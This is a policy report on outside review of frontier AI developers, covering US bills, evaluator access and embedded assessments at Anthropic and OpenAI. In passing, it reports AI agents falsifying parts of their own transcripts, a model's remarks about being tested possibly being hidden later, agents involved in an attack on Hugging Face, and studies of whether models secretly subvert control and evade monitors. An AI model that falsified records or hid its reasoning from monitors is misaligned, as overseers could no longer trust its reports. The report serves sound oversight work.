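The schedule for regular reports isn't tied to model releases, so a developer could launch a model in April and the next report might not arrive until September. The bill partly addresses this by requiring a supplementary report within seven days if the IVO concludes that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds. The government could also order an extra assessment, for example after a substantial change to a model. These provisions help only if somebody notices the problem in time, and the bill doesn't require an IVO's approval for an ordinary release.

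*The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, praises the bill for keeping detailed technical standards out of the law and for drawing on the expertise and "competitive incentives" of specialists. The first argument is strong, because Congress would struggle to update a list of approved tests as quickly as the models change. The argument about competition is more doubtful. An IVO might compete by finding risks that others miss, but the developer would choose its own IVO and could prefer one with undemanding methods.

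The bill contains several protections against this. Every assessment would have to meet minimum requirements, IVOs would have to report their sources of funding, and the Government Accountability Office would examine their independence each year. An IVO could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to act. These protections go beyond Gujarat's original system, but the bill lacks the random assignment and routine repeat measurements of the reformed system. The Under Secretary could, however, order a reassessment to check an IVO's findings.

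The first adequacy review could begin more than 18 months after enactment if everyone used all the time allowed. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules and would then have to license an IVO with enough capacity to accept work. Developers already in the top tier would have up to a year after that to hire one.

The main dispute over the bill has been its effect on state law. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of the clause's targets. Illinois could therefore have lost its audit requirement before the first audit took place.

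On 19 November 2026 Trahan, one of the bill's two lead sponsors, released a summary of a revised version that would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. The full text was still unpublished on 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Under the revised version, a developer might still need only one compliance audit. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that Illinois has a procedure for accepting compliance with federal audit rules at least substantially equivalent to its own.

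### Gottheimer's government review

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. The bill would have the government examine AI models itself. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a covered model before its first release and again before deploying a substantially modified version. They would also have to provide information about the model's training, safety tests and planned deployment.

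The NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyber threats or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30. This is considerably longer than outside evaluators often get. Developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deployment, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

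This would make a voluntary arrangement compulsory. In an executive order signed on 2 June 2026, President Trump told agencies to create a framework under which developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order explicitly rules out using that framework to require a licence or permit for new models.

Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. He has a point about clearances, since a private evaluator can't compare a model's answers with classified knowledge of weapons. But the NSA's review would be narrower than an IVO's, because it would focus on dangerous capabilities rather than on whether the company's governance is sound or its staff could control the model inside the company.

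The two bills would complement each other fairly well, because the NSA could test each new model before release while an IVO examined the company continuously. Congress would have to decide whether the benefit justified having two sets of reviewers ask for much of the same information.

Neither bill had become law by the start of December 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no action on the FRONTIER Act by early September beyond referral to two House committees, and Gottheimer's bill went to the Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees. If the current Congress does not pass them before it ends in early January 2027, both will lapse and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

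Democrats will then control both chambers. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects them to press for legislation on frontier model safety but warns that divided government makes its scope and timing uncertain. Other versions are likely. Representative Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, is drafting his own bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

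### The duties compared

The table covers only the duties that concern outside review.

| Instrument | Type of review | Reviewer | Timing | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code (voluntary to sign) | Testing, with two exceptions | Chosen by developer | Before release | Summary, if necessary for managing systemic risk |
| California SB 53; New York RAISE Act | None required | Developer's choice whether to use one | California since 2026; New York from 2027 | Extent of outside evaluators' involvement |
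| California SB 813 (bill as introduced) | Adequacy, optional | Private body designated by the state | When developer seeks certification | No general duty to publish the full review |
| Illinois SB 315 | Compliance | Hired by developer | Annually from 2028 | Summary and redacted report |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Probably compliance | Hired by developer | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026 | None reported |
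| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Compliance | Hired by developer | Annually | Summary and redacted report |
| FRONTIER Act (bill), top tier | Adequacy | Licensed IVO, hired by developer | At least every six months | Summary and redacted report |
| Gottheimer bill | Testing and review of safety information | NSA | Before release | None reported |

### Public comment on a particular model

The enacted laws, the EU code and the FRONTIER Act do not provide for public comment on a particular model before its release. Press accounts of the White House accord and MeriTalk's account of the Gottheimer bill do not mention such a procedure either.

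The FRONTIER Act would let the public comment on the government's general rules, because ordinary federal procedure would require the Under Secretary to publish draft regulations and consider comments on them. People could comment on the minimum contents of a safety framework, the independence of IVOs or what counts as a substantial change to a model. The answers could affect every later review. But commenting on general rules would not satisfy someone concerned about a particular model, just as a resident near a proposed quarry would want a say on that quarry and not only on the national rules for quarries.

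Developers must also give the public a way to contact them. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* lists this among the required contents of the Illinois transparency report, and the FRONTIER Act has a similar provision. This requirement is much weaker than a consultation, because it includes neither a comment period nor a duty to explain how the company dealt with objections. The timing is also poor, because a developer may publish the report at the same moment it releases the model.

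The FRONTIER Act would also let anyone confidentially report a critical safety incident to the government. The Under Secretary would have to review every report from a developer, but would not have to review reports from the public.

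## Access: what outside reviewers may see

A law can require a developer to hire an outside reviewer, but the reviewer won't learn much from seeing only a finished product for a few days. Developers have given outsiders very different degrees of access, and each suits some questions better than others.

### Five levels of access

Suppose a developer claims that its new model won't help an amateur produce a dangerous virus, and that the company would quickly notice if the model misbehaved while working for company staff.

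Anyone with access to the public product can ask it for help with the virus and see whether it refuses. But a refusal is hard to interpret, because the model may be unable to help or a filter may have blocked a correct answer. This test is also possible only after the model has been released.

An evaluator with an interface to an unreleased model can automatically send it thousands of questions before the launch. The results can arrive in time to affect the release decision, but when the model doesn't answer a question, the evaluator still can't tell whether it lacks the information or a filter blocked the answer. The developer may also change the model after the test.

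Testing a version without safeguards helps show whether a model has dangerous knowledge. The developer either turns off the filters or supplies a "helpful-only" model, which it has not trained to refuse. The evaluator learns what a criminal could obtain if every safeguard failed, but not how likely the safeguards are to fail, so a full test needs the protected version as well. METR (2026) had both versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for an evaluation it published that June. It could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites METR research in which access to a model's reasoning raised the average rate at which monitors caught misbehaviour from 52% to 80%.

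Access to a model's internals means access to its weights, to its calculations while answering, or to tools for training it further. An evaluator could test whether a little extra training stops the model from refusing harmful requests, which someone who stole the weights would probably try. Copies saved during training can also show when an unwanted behavior appeared. Charnock and colleagues cite a study of OpenAI's o3 in which the model's remarks about being tested rose from 2% to over 20% during one phase of training. A model may later learn to leave such remarks out of its written reasoning, which would make the final version look better than it is.

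An evaluator who has studied only the model can't check whether the company would notice misbehaviour. That depends on the company's monitoring software and on what its staff do when an alarm goes off. Employee-like access lets evaluators use the company's systems, read its documents and question its staff, much as an employee who assesses risks would. OpenAI, for example, had reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of its internal agents' activity. That figure may well have been accurate, but the monitors that read agents' reasoning were not running on the cybersecurity evaluations that led to the attack on Hugging Face. Nobody could have found that gap by questioning the model from outside.

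An evaluator with employee-like access can still overlook a problem that no employee knows about, and even full access does not determine how much risk is acceptable.

A developer can also describe its practices to reviewers without giving them access to its systems. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and answered a detailed questionnaire about monitoring and internal use. According to Charnock and colleagues, the questionnaire produced information that was not public. Answering questions takes much less work than hosting evaluators, but an evaluator who only reads the answers can't test them against the developer's systems.

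Developers seem to have rarely given outside reviewers access to a model's internals before release. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, OpenAI said it had given some evaluators a helpful-only model, and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI said it had turned off the filters. Neither reported letting evaluators train a model further or examine its weights.

### How long evaluators get

The survey also asked companies for the longest continuous access they had given any outside evaluator before release. OpenAI chose more than two weeks rather than the next option, more than three. Zhipu chose more than three weeks, but wrote that it "intend[s]" to share its model with evaluators it preferred not to name, so its answer may describe planned access rather than access already given. xAI had commissioned no outside testing before release. The answers are self-reported and cover only the longest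 access given, so many evaluators probably had less time.

In the earlier examples, the longest access OpenAI gave reviewers was shorter than the 20 business days that the AEF-1 standard says an evaluation often needs. In the newer ones, SecureBio had four business days with OpenAI's Astra in 2026, while Apollo Research is to work inside OpenAI for four months under a November agreement, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). But SecureBio was checking one model before its launch, and Apollo will study several.

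Limits on the number of questions can matter as much as the deadline. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its evaluators had higher quotas than ordinary customers but still had caps, while Zhipu reported no caps. If a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of 10,000, an evaluator needs about 30,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. With a cap of 2,000 conversations a day, this takes 15 days. An evaluator with only four days would miss the problem almost half the time and could truthfully report finding nothing.

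Access also lets the developer see the evaluator's methods. A developer that keeps the test questions could train a later model on them, perhaps by accident, and the test would lose much of its value. OpenAI said evaluators could ask it not to retain their data, but that this was not always technically possible before release.

### The first embedded assessments

Embedded assessments give evaluators employee-like access. METR did the first one at Anthropic in March 2026. At OpenAI that summer, METR and Redwood Research worked on a test of the system that monitors the company's internal agents and, separately, on an investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

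| | Anthropic's monitoring | OpenAI's monitoring | Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | One from METR | One each from METR and Redwood | Two from METR, one from Redwood |
| Length | Three weeks | Three weeks, 21 July to 11 August | Six days on site, extended from two |
| Access | Part of the internal monitoring and security systems | Code, monitor settings, documents and about a dozen staff interviews | Records of agents' actions and messages, and answers to follow-up questions |
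| Main limits | Apparently did not assess how staff handled alerts | Covered the system only as it stood on 21 July | No chance to question the model involved or examine infrastructure data directly |

Both monitoring tests found weaknesses that the companies had not known about. METR reported several at Anthropic, where one person had examined only part of the system. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a "deep level of access" at OpenAI and a 61-page report for the company's researchers and security staff. Neither result is evidence that the unexamined parts were safe.

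According to CNA, OpenAI said it had fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. An assessment with a fixed end date easily leaves this gap, since the developer may finish the repairs after the assessment is over.

The attack was harder to investigate. The evaluators had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to examine. At five seconds per entry, one person would need more than 200 eight-hour days to read the messages alone. The team therefore delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which cost roughly $400,000 in computing credits. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the evaluators, later wrote that the agents' analysis was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", as Mother Jones noted.

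About 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts, and agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts the evaluators reviewed. More time would have helped the evaluators read the transcripts, but they also needed access to the model and the underlying systems to check whether the transcripts were accurate.

### The argument for working inside

Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation GovAI, argue that embedding evaluators in a company's offices would make reviews both deeper and safer. Remote evaluators need passwords or digital keys that work over the internet, and a thief can steal those, as METR learned in 2026. Embedding brings strangers into the building, but the company can supervise them there and make them use its own computers.

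A review's depth depends partly on whether evaluators can follow up on unexpected findings. During the Hugging Face investigation, the evaluators asked how OpenAI had assembled the records and requested a more complete set. They could have done this by email, but sensitive requests are easier to make in person. Evaluators who already know the systems could also respond faster to the next incident, and might prevent it by finding the weakness first. OpenAI has said that the Hugging Face attack slowed its model development at great cost, so preventing another would also benefit the company.

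Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) also argues that final tests come too late for risks that arise during internal use, and that many risks depend as much on a company's controls and procedures as on the model.

These arguments come largely from people close to the field. Apollo does this work itself, and METR's David Rein and Apollo's chief executive commented on Charnock and colleagues' paper. The practical evidence also comes from only a few short projects. Still, the finding that weaknesses existed doesn't depend on the evaluators' opinions, and both Anthropic and OpenAI acted on it.

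Placing outside evaluators in a company's office isn't enough by itself. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that remote evaluators could in theory have the same access as remote employees, and most of the benefits they describe come from that access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if the company gives their findings little weight.

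### Information, duration, timing and terms

Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to combine evidence from systems, staff and documents. For example, a company's policy might require someone to review every serious alert within an hour. The policy alone would show only what the company intended, so an evaluator could also trigger a test alert, time the response and ask the person on duty what happens at weekends.

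Evaluators would get the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments or, where appropriate, senior researchers who work on making models behave as intended. The developer would grant requests for more information by default and give a specific reason for any refusal. This rule is sensible because evaluators often can't know what to ask for until they have seen the systems. It would be stronger if the developer also had to certify that the records it supplied were complete, as the US Interior Department requires of companies that write their own environmental studies.

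An assessment could last a fixed time, continue until the evaluators have answered agreed questions, or be permanent. A fixed period is easy to plan but gives evaluators a reason to ignore a surprising lead in the last week. Continuing until the questions are answered avoids this, though the two sides may disagree about when the evidence is sufficient. Charnock and colleagues prefer a permanent presence because companies change their models and monitoring so often that a finding can soon be out of date.

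Charnock and colleagues compare embedded evaluators with the resident inspectors at US nuclear plants. The US regulator stations at least two at each plant. These inspectors are backed by the regulator's legal powers, whereas an embedded evaluator stays only as long as the developer agrees. Permanent evaluators may also grow too friendly with the staff they see every day, so Charnock and colleagues suggest that fellow evaluators who work elsewhere check their findings.

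There may not yet be enough outside evaluators to place a permanent team at each large developer. Placing two at each of the six companies that signed the White House accord would take only 12 people, but two could hardly cover monitoring, security and the model's behaviour at a large developer. METR is already short of staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access at the company, which should show how much one permanent team can cover.

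If evaluators can't be present permanently, someone has to decide when they visit. A developer that decides case by case can invite them when it expects a good result. Regular visits prevent this, but they give the developer time to prepare. The parties could instead agree on events that trigger a review, such as a serious incident or a large jump in a model's abilities, although evaluators would often depend on the developer to tell them when one had happened.

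Unannounced visits, which are normal in food and drug manufacturing, would better show how a company operates on an ordinary day. They are hard to arrange if the company must first vet the visitors and prepare their computers. Vetting a pool of evaluators in advance would remove part of that difficulty.

Charnock and colleagues recommend settling the terms before work begins, including access rights, the handling of secrets, conflicts of interest and protection from lawsuits. Security measures such as escorts and activity logs can make a developer willing to show more. But if the developer controls the evaluators' notes or can watch every conversation, it may learn which problem they are pursuing and who told them about it.

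### Trade secrets, lawsuits and cost

According to CNA, AI companies worry that evaluators working in their offices could take valuable information to rivals. Evaluators may overhear conversations or see projects unrelated to their review. Charnock and colleagues propose limiting evaluators' permissions, keeping them away from unrelated work and making them wait before joining a competitor. They argue that strict enough limits could make evaluators less of a risk in some respects than the company's own employees, who may be free to move straight to a rival.

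This answer works well for an evaluator who changes jobs, but less well for one whose next assignment is at a competitor. METR has already worked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. Even if its staff leave their laptops behind, they will remember how one company solved a problem when they see another struggling with it. Assigning different people to each developer would help, but would require more evaluators.

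Companies also have a legal reason for caution. After a data breach at the bank Capital One, a US court ordered the bank to hand over a security consultant's report on the breach. A court could similarly demand an AI evaluator's findings. The concern is realistic because California has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and dozens of other incidents, according to a November 2026 report by ITPro.

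An agreement can require evaluators to tell the developer about a legal demand, where the law allows, and to ask a court to keep sensitive material confidential. Charnock and colleagues still conclude that developers will mostly have to accept the legal risk, because a review that could never reveal wrongdoing would have little value. Their more worrying point is that voluntary embedding is unfair to careful companies. A company that invites evaluators creates evidence someone could use against it, which a careless company can avoid by inviting nobody. A legal duty on every large developer to embed evaluators would remove that advantage.

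The objection about cost is weaker for developers, who have to provide vetting, equipment and staff time but already do much of this for every new employee. Evaluators have the more serious problem, because anyone who spends months inside one company is unavailable to test other companies' models before release. Standard contracts would save both sides some time, and growing demand may eventually attract more people to the work.

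### Private conversations with staff

Employees know things that nobody has written down, such as which alarms their colleagues routinely ignore. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said of employees, "They tell you what you're missing" (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Evaluators need to hear this information, and can compare what staff say with the company's official account.

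OpenAI dismissed three employees in October 2026, raising doubts about how freely staff could communicate with outside reviewers. The company said they had violated its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, told CNBC they believed they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders.

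OpenAI disputed that characterisation and said working closely with independent safety organisations remained a core part of its safety work. The two accounts don't necessarily conflict. If the researchers shared information without permission, they could have thought they were helping with a safety review while the company considered it a breach of its rules. An outsider would need to know what they shared and what the rules allowed to judge whether the dismissals were fair.

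Whoever is right, other employees may now be more careful about what they say. A company needs to protect its secrets, and it can't let staff share whatever they like with anyone they call an evaluator. But staff who don't know what they may share will tend to share much less than they're allowed to, and the evaluator won't know what they left out.

An interview is also less useful if the employee's managers can find out who said what. Under the terms Apollo described for its work at OpenAI in November, OpenAI approves in advance which employees assessors may interview. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An engineer who wants to report that her manager ignored a warning would therefore have to identify herself to the company first. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't already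 approved, and that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet.

A better agreement would state in writing what any employee may tell an evaluator in private, and prohibit punishing anyone who stays within those limits. Charnock and colleagues also want agreements to preserve whistleblowers' rights, with protection against retaliation and exceptions to confidentiality. Embedded evaluators would still depend on people's willingness to talk, because they can't summon witnesses as a commission at Quebec's public hearings office can.

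### Reviewers nobody invited

Researchers without an invitation can generally use only the public product, often under terms of service that forbid safety research. Even a sympathetic developer may struggle to recognise them, because someone testing a safeguard can type the same words as someone trying to misuse the model, and an automatic system may close both accounts.

In an open letter of March 2024, researchers asked AI developers for a safe harbour, meaning a promise not to sue people or suspend their accounts for good-faith testing within stated limits. The protection against suspension may matter more in daily work, since losing an account ends a test immediately, while a lawsuit is a more distant threat.

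One model comes from cybersecurity, where the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency recommends that organisations treat good-faith research under their published policies as authorised and commit not to take legal action over it. The difficulty in AI is protecting honest testers without giving criminals an excuse. A developer could ask testers to register and to report serious flaws privately before making them public. But if the developer decides who may register, it can turn away its harshest critics, so it would be better for an outside body, such as a university, to handle applications.

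The proposal seems to have made limited progress. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that independent testers of its released models may publish their results without the company's approval, but this is not a promise to keep their accounts open. In September 2026, Charnock and colleagues still described a safe harbour as one option for contracts between developers and embedded evaluators. Such a contract would protect people who already have the developer's permission, but not the uninvited researchers whom the 2024 letter sought to protect.

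## Disclosure: what reviewers may publish

Reviewers to whom a developer gives internal access can learn much more than the public, but they usually have to give the developer some control over what they publish. Whether that control is reasonable depends on what the developer withholds and on whether readers can tell that something was withheld.

### Disclosure and transparency of review

Disclosure means giving particular information to particular people. Transparency of review means showing outsiders how the reviewers worked, including what they had access to, who funded them and what the developer removed. A report can disclose a lot of information but show little about how the review was done, or the reverse.

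A report can be fully transparent about a review while disclosing very little about the dangerous subject under review. Suppose an evaluator tests whether a model can help someone make a virus more contagious. Its public report leaves out the questions and the model's best answers because a reader could misuse them. But it states that three biologists had access to the model without its safeguards for eight days, that the developer covered their costs, and that they ran out of time for two planned tests. It also states that the developer removed two passages because they were dangerous and a third to protect a training method, and that readers can't check one of the conclusions without the third passage.

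Another evaluator might publish 300 pages of conversations with a model without mentioning that the developer chose the topics and removed a chapter on cyberattacks. Readers would get far more information but probably be misled.

Some evaluators already publish this kind of information about their reviews. METR's *Featured Research*, a list of the nonprofit's work, marks each evaluation as a partnership or as having "no company involvement", the label given to its tests of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. In its 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk, METR listed the kinds of evidence behind the company's claims, such as test results and the behaviour of released models, without reproducing all of it.

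### Reasons for withholding

Developers and evaluators have five main reasons to withhold something: hazard, trade secrets, privacy, legal privilege and embarrassment. They don't deserve equal respect.

The strongest reason to withhold details is that publishing a working method for making a weapon could get people killed. Canada's AI safety institute, in an article summarised by the AI Security Institute, argues for maximum transparency about an evaluation's purpose and methods while withholding details such as weapons-related test data and ways around safeguards. It also wants to keep test material out of later models' training data. To decide what counts as hazardous, the biosecurity evaluator SecureBio uses an existing list of dangerous topics or consults academics, civil society and governments, so the developer doesn't decide alone.

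Protecting trade secrets is also a legitimate reason to withhold information, since a company that spent heavily on a training method would lose by giving it to competitors. But the same information may be evidence about safety. If a new training method makes a model better at hiding its intentions, a reviewer can't fully explain the risk without describing the method. Secrecy can justify leaving the method out of a published review, but it is a poor reason not to disclose that the method creates a risk.

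Protecting the privacy of customers and employees seldom prevents a reviewer from reporting a finding, because the reviewer can remove names or give totals. In American law, legal privilege protects what clients and lawyers tell each other in order to get legal advice, but not the underlying facts. A company can keep its lawyer's opinion of an incident private, but emailing the lawyer a record of what its agents did doesn't make that record privileged.

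Embarrassment does not justify withholding a finding. No company gives it as a reason, so it is hard to detect when the company offers a better one. OpenAI published its figure for the agent activity that its monitoring missed, which was less than 0.1%. A company whose figure was 20% might withhold it on security grounds, with some justification, because an attacker could exploit the gap. One useful check is whether the developer has published the same kind of number when it was flattering.

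### Article 4 of the Aarhus Convention

The same conflict arises in European environmental law. Under Article 4 of the Aarhus Convention, anyone can ask a public authority for environmental information without giving a reason, and the authority normally has a month to answer. It may refuse if disclosure would harm interests such as public security, court proceedings, personal data, intellectual property and legally protected commercial secrets. It may also withhold information, such as the nesting site of a rare bird, to protect the environment.

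The authority must interpret these exceptions narrowly and take into account the public interest in disclosure. If it can separate the confidential part of a document from the rest, it must release the rest. When it refuses a written request, it must give its reasons in writing and tell the applicant how to appeal.

The exception for commercial secrets is also limited in that the authority must disclose information on emissions that is relevant to protecting the environment. A chemical plant can therefore keep its recipe secret, but not what comes out of its chimney. Under the Convention's other exceptions, the fact that information concerns emissions is only a factor in favour of disclosure. For information on emissions, a 2003 EU directive rules out several of those exceptions, including the one for personal data.

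The EU's Court of Justice interpreted "emissions" broadly in 2016, after a Dutch bee-protection foundation asked for documents about Bayer's pesticides. The court ruled that emissions include the foreseeable release of a pesticide in normal use, and that information on emissions includes what people need to check whether the authority assessed them correctly. The second part matters more for AI because it gives the public a right to evidence as well as conclusions.

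For an AI company, the closest equivalent to an emission is the effect its models have on people outside the company. Examples include how often a safeguard fails and how many times an agent has entered someone else's computer. The model's architecture and training method would be the equivalent of the recipe. A rule based on this distinction would settle many disputes about redactions, but it wouldn't cover a danger still inside the company, such as a sudden increase in the speed of its research.

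Copying Article 4 whole would also let an authority withhold information that somebody supplied voluntarily and doesn't want released. Developers give the British and American testing institutes almost everything voluntarily, so this exception could cover most of what the institutes know. The Convention also applies mainly to information that public authorities hold, and METR isn't one.

### The negotiations over publication

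In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that external evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence". In private negotiations, however, both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, which relied on unnamed people familiar with the talks. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seem to have progressed.

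One proposal for keeping secrets from rivals was to have the company's employees watch the evaluators work. Another was to bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. METR has since made agreements with both companies, so the second restriction, if it exists, presumably applies to individual evaluators.

Evaluators themselves can also make leaks less likely. METR allows only approved devices to access most of its services, limits which programs can run on its computers, and lets researchers see conversations only from models they are authorised to study (METR, 2026).

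Anthropic told Reuters that the report did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

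That practice had at least one exception. For the test of OpenAI's monitoring in July and August, METR and Redwood Research agreed to publish only a broad summary and could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Readers of the summary therefore can't tell how much, if anything, OpenAI removed. The two groups said they expected more transparency in future.

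A developer can also influence a report without redacting it. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, which relays Reuters' reporting, says that OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the report on the Hugging Face attack and removed non-public information. The researchers said their main conclusions had survived. The published version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), begins with a statement that OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions "except where explicitly noted". Such a statement is good practice, but readers can't tell from it whether the developer persuaded the evaluators to describe an alarming finding more calmly.

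### Anthropic's agreement of 15 October 2026

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR one week after the talks reportedly changed. Six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic's employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk (the risk that a model pursues the wrong goals), according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Customer data, legally privileged information and details of the models' architecture are off limits.

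METR can publish assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require METR to redact information in narrow categories defined in advance. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* gives customer data, privileged information and certain architecture details as examples. If these were the only categories, the right to redact would have little effect, because METR isn't supposed to see most of that information anyway. But Anthropic also said it can't publish everything about its computing resources or training, and redaction would have a much larger effect if a category covered those subjects.

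METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. This is probably the most valuable clause in the agreement, because Anthropic would look bad if METR called a redaction unjustified and so has a reason to redact sparingly. But METR cannot appeal a redaction to anyone else, whereas someone who asks a European authority for environmental information can take a refusal to a court or another independent body.

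METR is so far the only evaluator with these terms. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First (SecureBio) | Information for a narrow investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions, which evaluators may publicly dispute |
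| Third (METR) | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic will consider giving it more access and freedom afterwards. Restricting new evaluators at first is understandable, since Anthropic doesn't yet know how they handle secrets. But a new evaluator that hopes for promotion to the second tier has a reason to soften criticism in its first report. Anthropic says that evaluators of frontier models should have expertise, independence, sufficient access and the freedom to publish without prior restrictions, but evaluators in its first tier lack that freedom.

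Anthropic compares the arrangement with banking supervision, in which regulators keep resident examiners inside the largest banks. METR has more freedom to publish than American bank examiners, whose reports are normally confidential by law. But unlike bank regulators, who can order a bank to change its behaviour, METR can't order Anthropic to do anything, so it depends much more on being able to publish.

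### OpenAI's agreements of 16 November 2026

OpenAI made separate arrangements with four assessors, whose access depends on what OpenAI and the assessor agree each task requires.

| Assessor | Task | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developer and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems and approved staff |
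| Goodfire | Analyse models' internal workings during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second assessment will cover monitoring | Checkpoints, records of training and tests, and monitoring records for that run |
| Transluce | Look for gaps in OpenAI's tests of how trained models behave | Models, safety documents and researchers whom OpenAI has approved |

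METR is to set its own priorities within the chosen training run. As Mother Jones noted, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this is narrower than the alignment assessment METR proposed in October. Goodfire's work is different in kind because it is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will also publish findings. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks this work looks a lot like contract work. His *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) also relays a report that Goodfire turned down a possible acquisition by OpenAI, which is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence.

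Apollo has published the terms of its review. Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months and test four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert control, that demanding tests do not make them subvert control, that they have not tried to during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt. Apollo will publish one report on training and another on testing, internal use and detection. Each will describe the methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions Apollo couldn't assess.

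OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo when sharing it is technically infeasible, or for security or intellectual property reasons. It can also ask Apollo to redact confidential information from the reports, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it cannot request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

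Under a special rule in the agreement, Apollo can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it (in effect, confirms it) or if Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team turned off a monitor for a weekend. Apollo could look for the gap in the monitoring records and publish what it found. If it couldn't get the records, it would have to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions, but the public presumably wouldn't learn that the monitor had been off.

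This rule is defensible, since employees can be mistaken and OpenAI shouldn't have to answer for office rumours that an assessor has published as fact. But reporters and investigators deal with the same problem by attributing a statement to a source and saying they couldn't confirm it, which Apollo's agreement appears to rule out. Under the agreement, OpenAI also controls both ways of confirming the engineer's account, because it can refuse the attestation and may be able to withhold the records.

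The terms for METR at Anthropic and Apollo at OpenAI are easiest to compare side by side.

| Clause | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessors | Selected resources for a defined assessment |
| Grounds for refusing access | Customer data, legal privilege, model architecture | Technical infeasibility, security, intellectual property |
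| Conversations with staff | Staff may share information as with a colleague, outside the excluded categories | Approved staff; OpenAI must be involved before substantive talks with others |
| Control over conclusions | No veto | No redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable |
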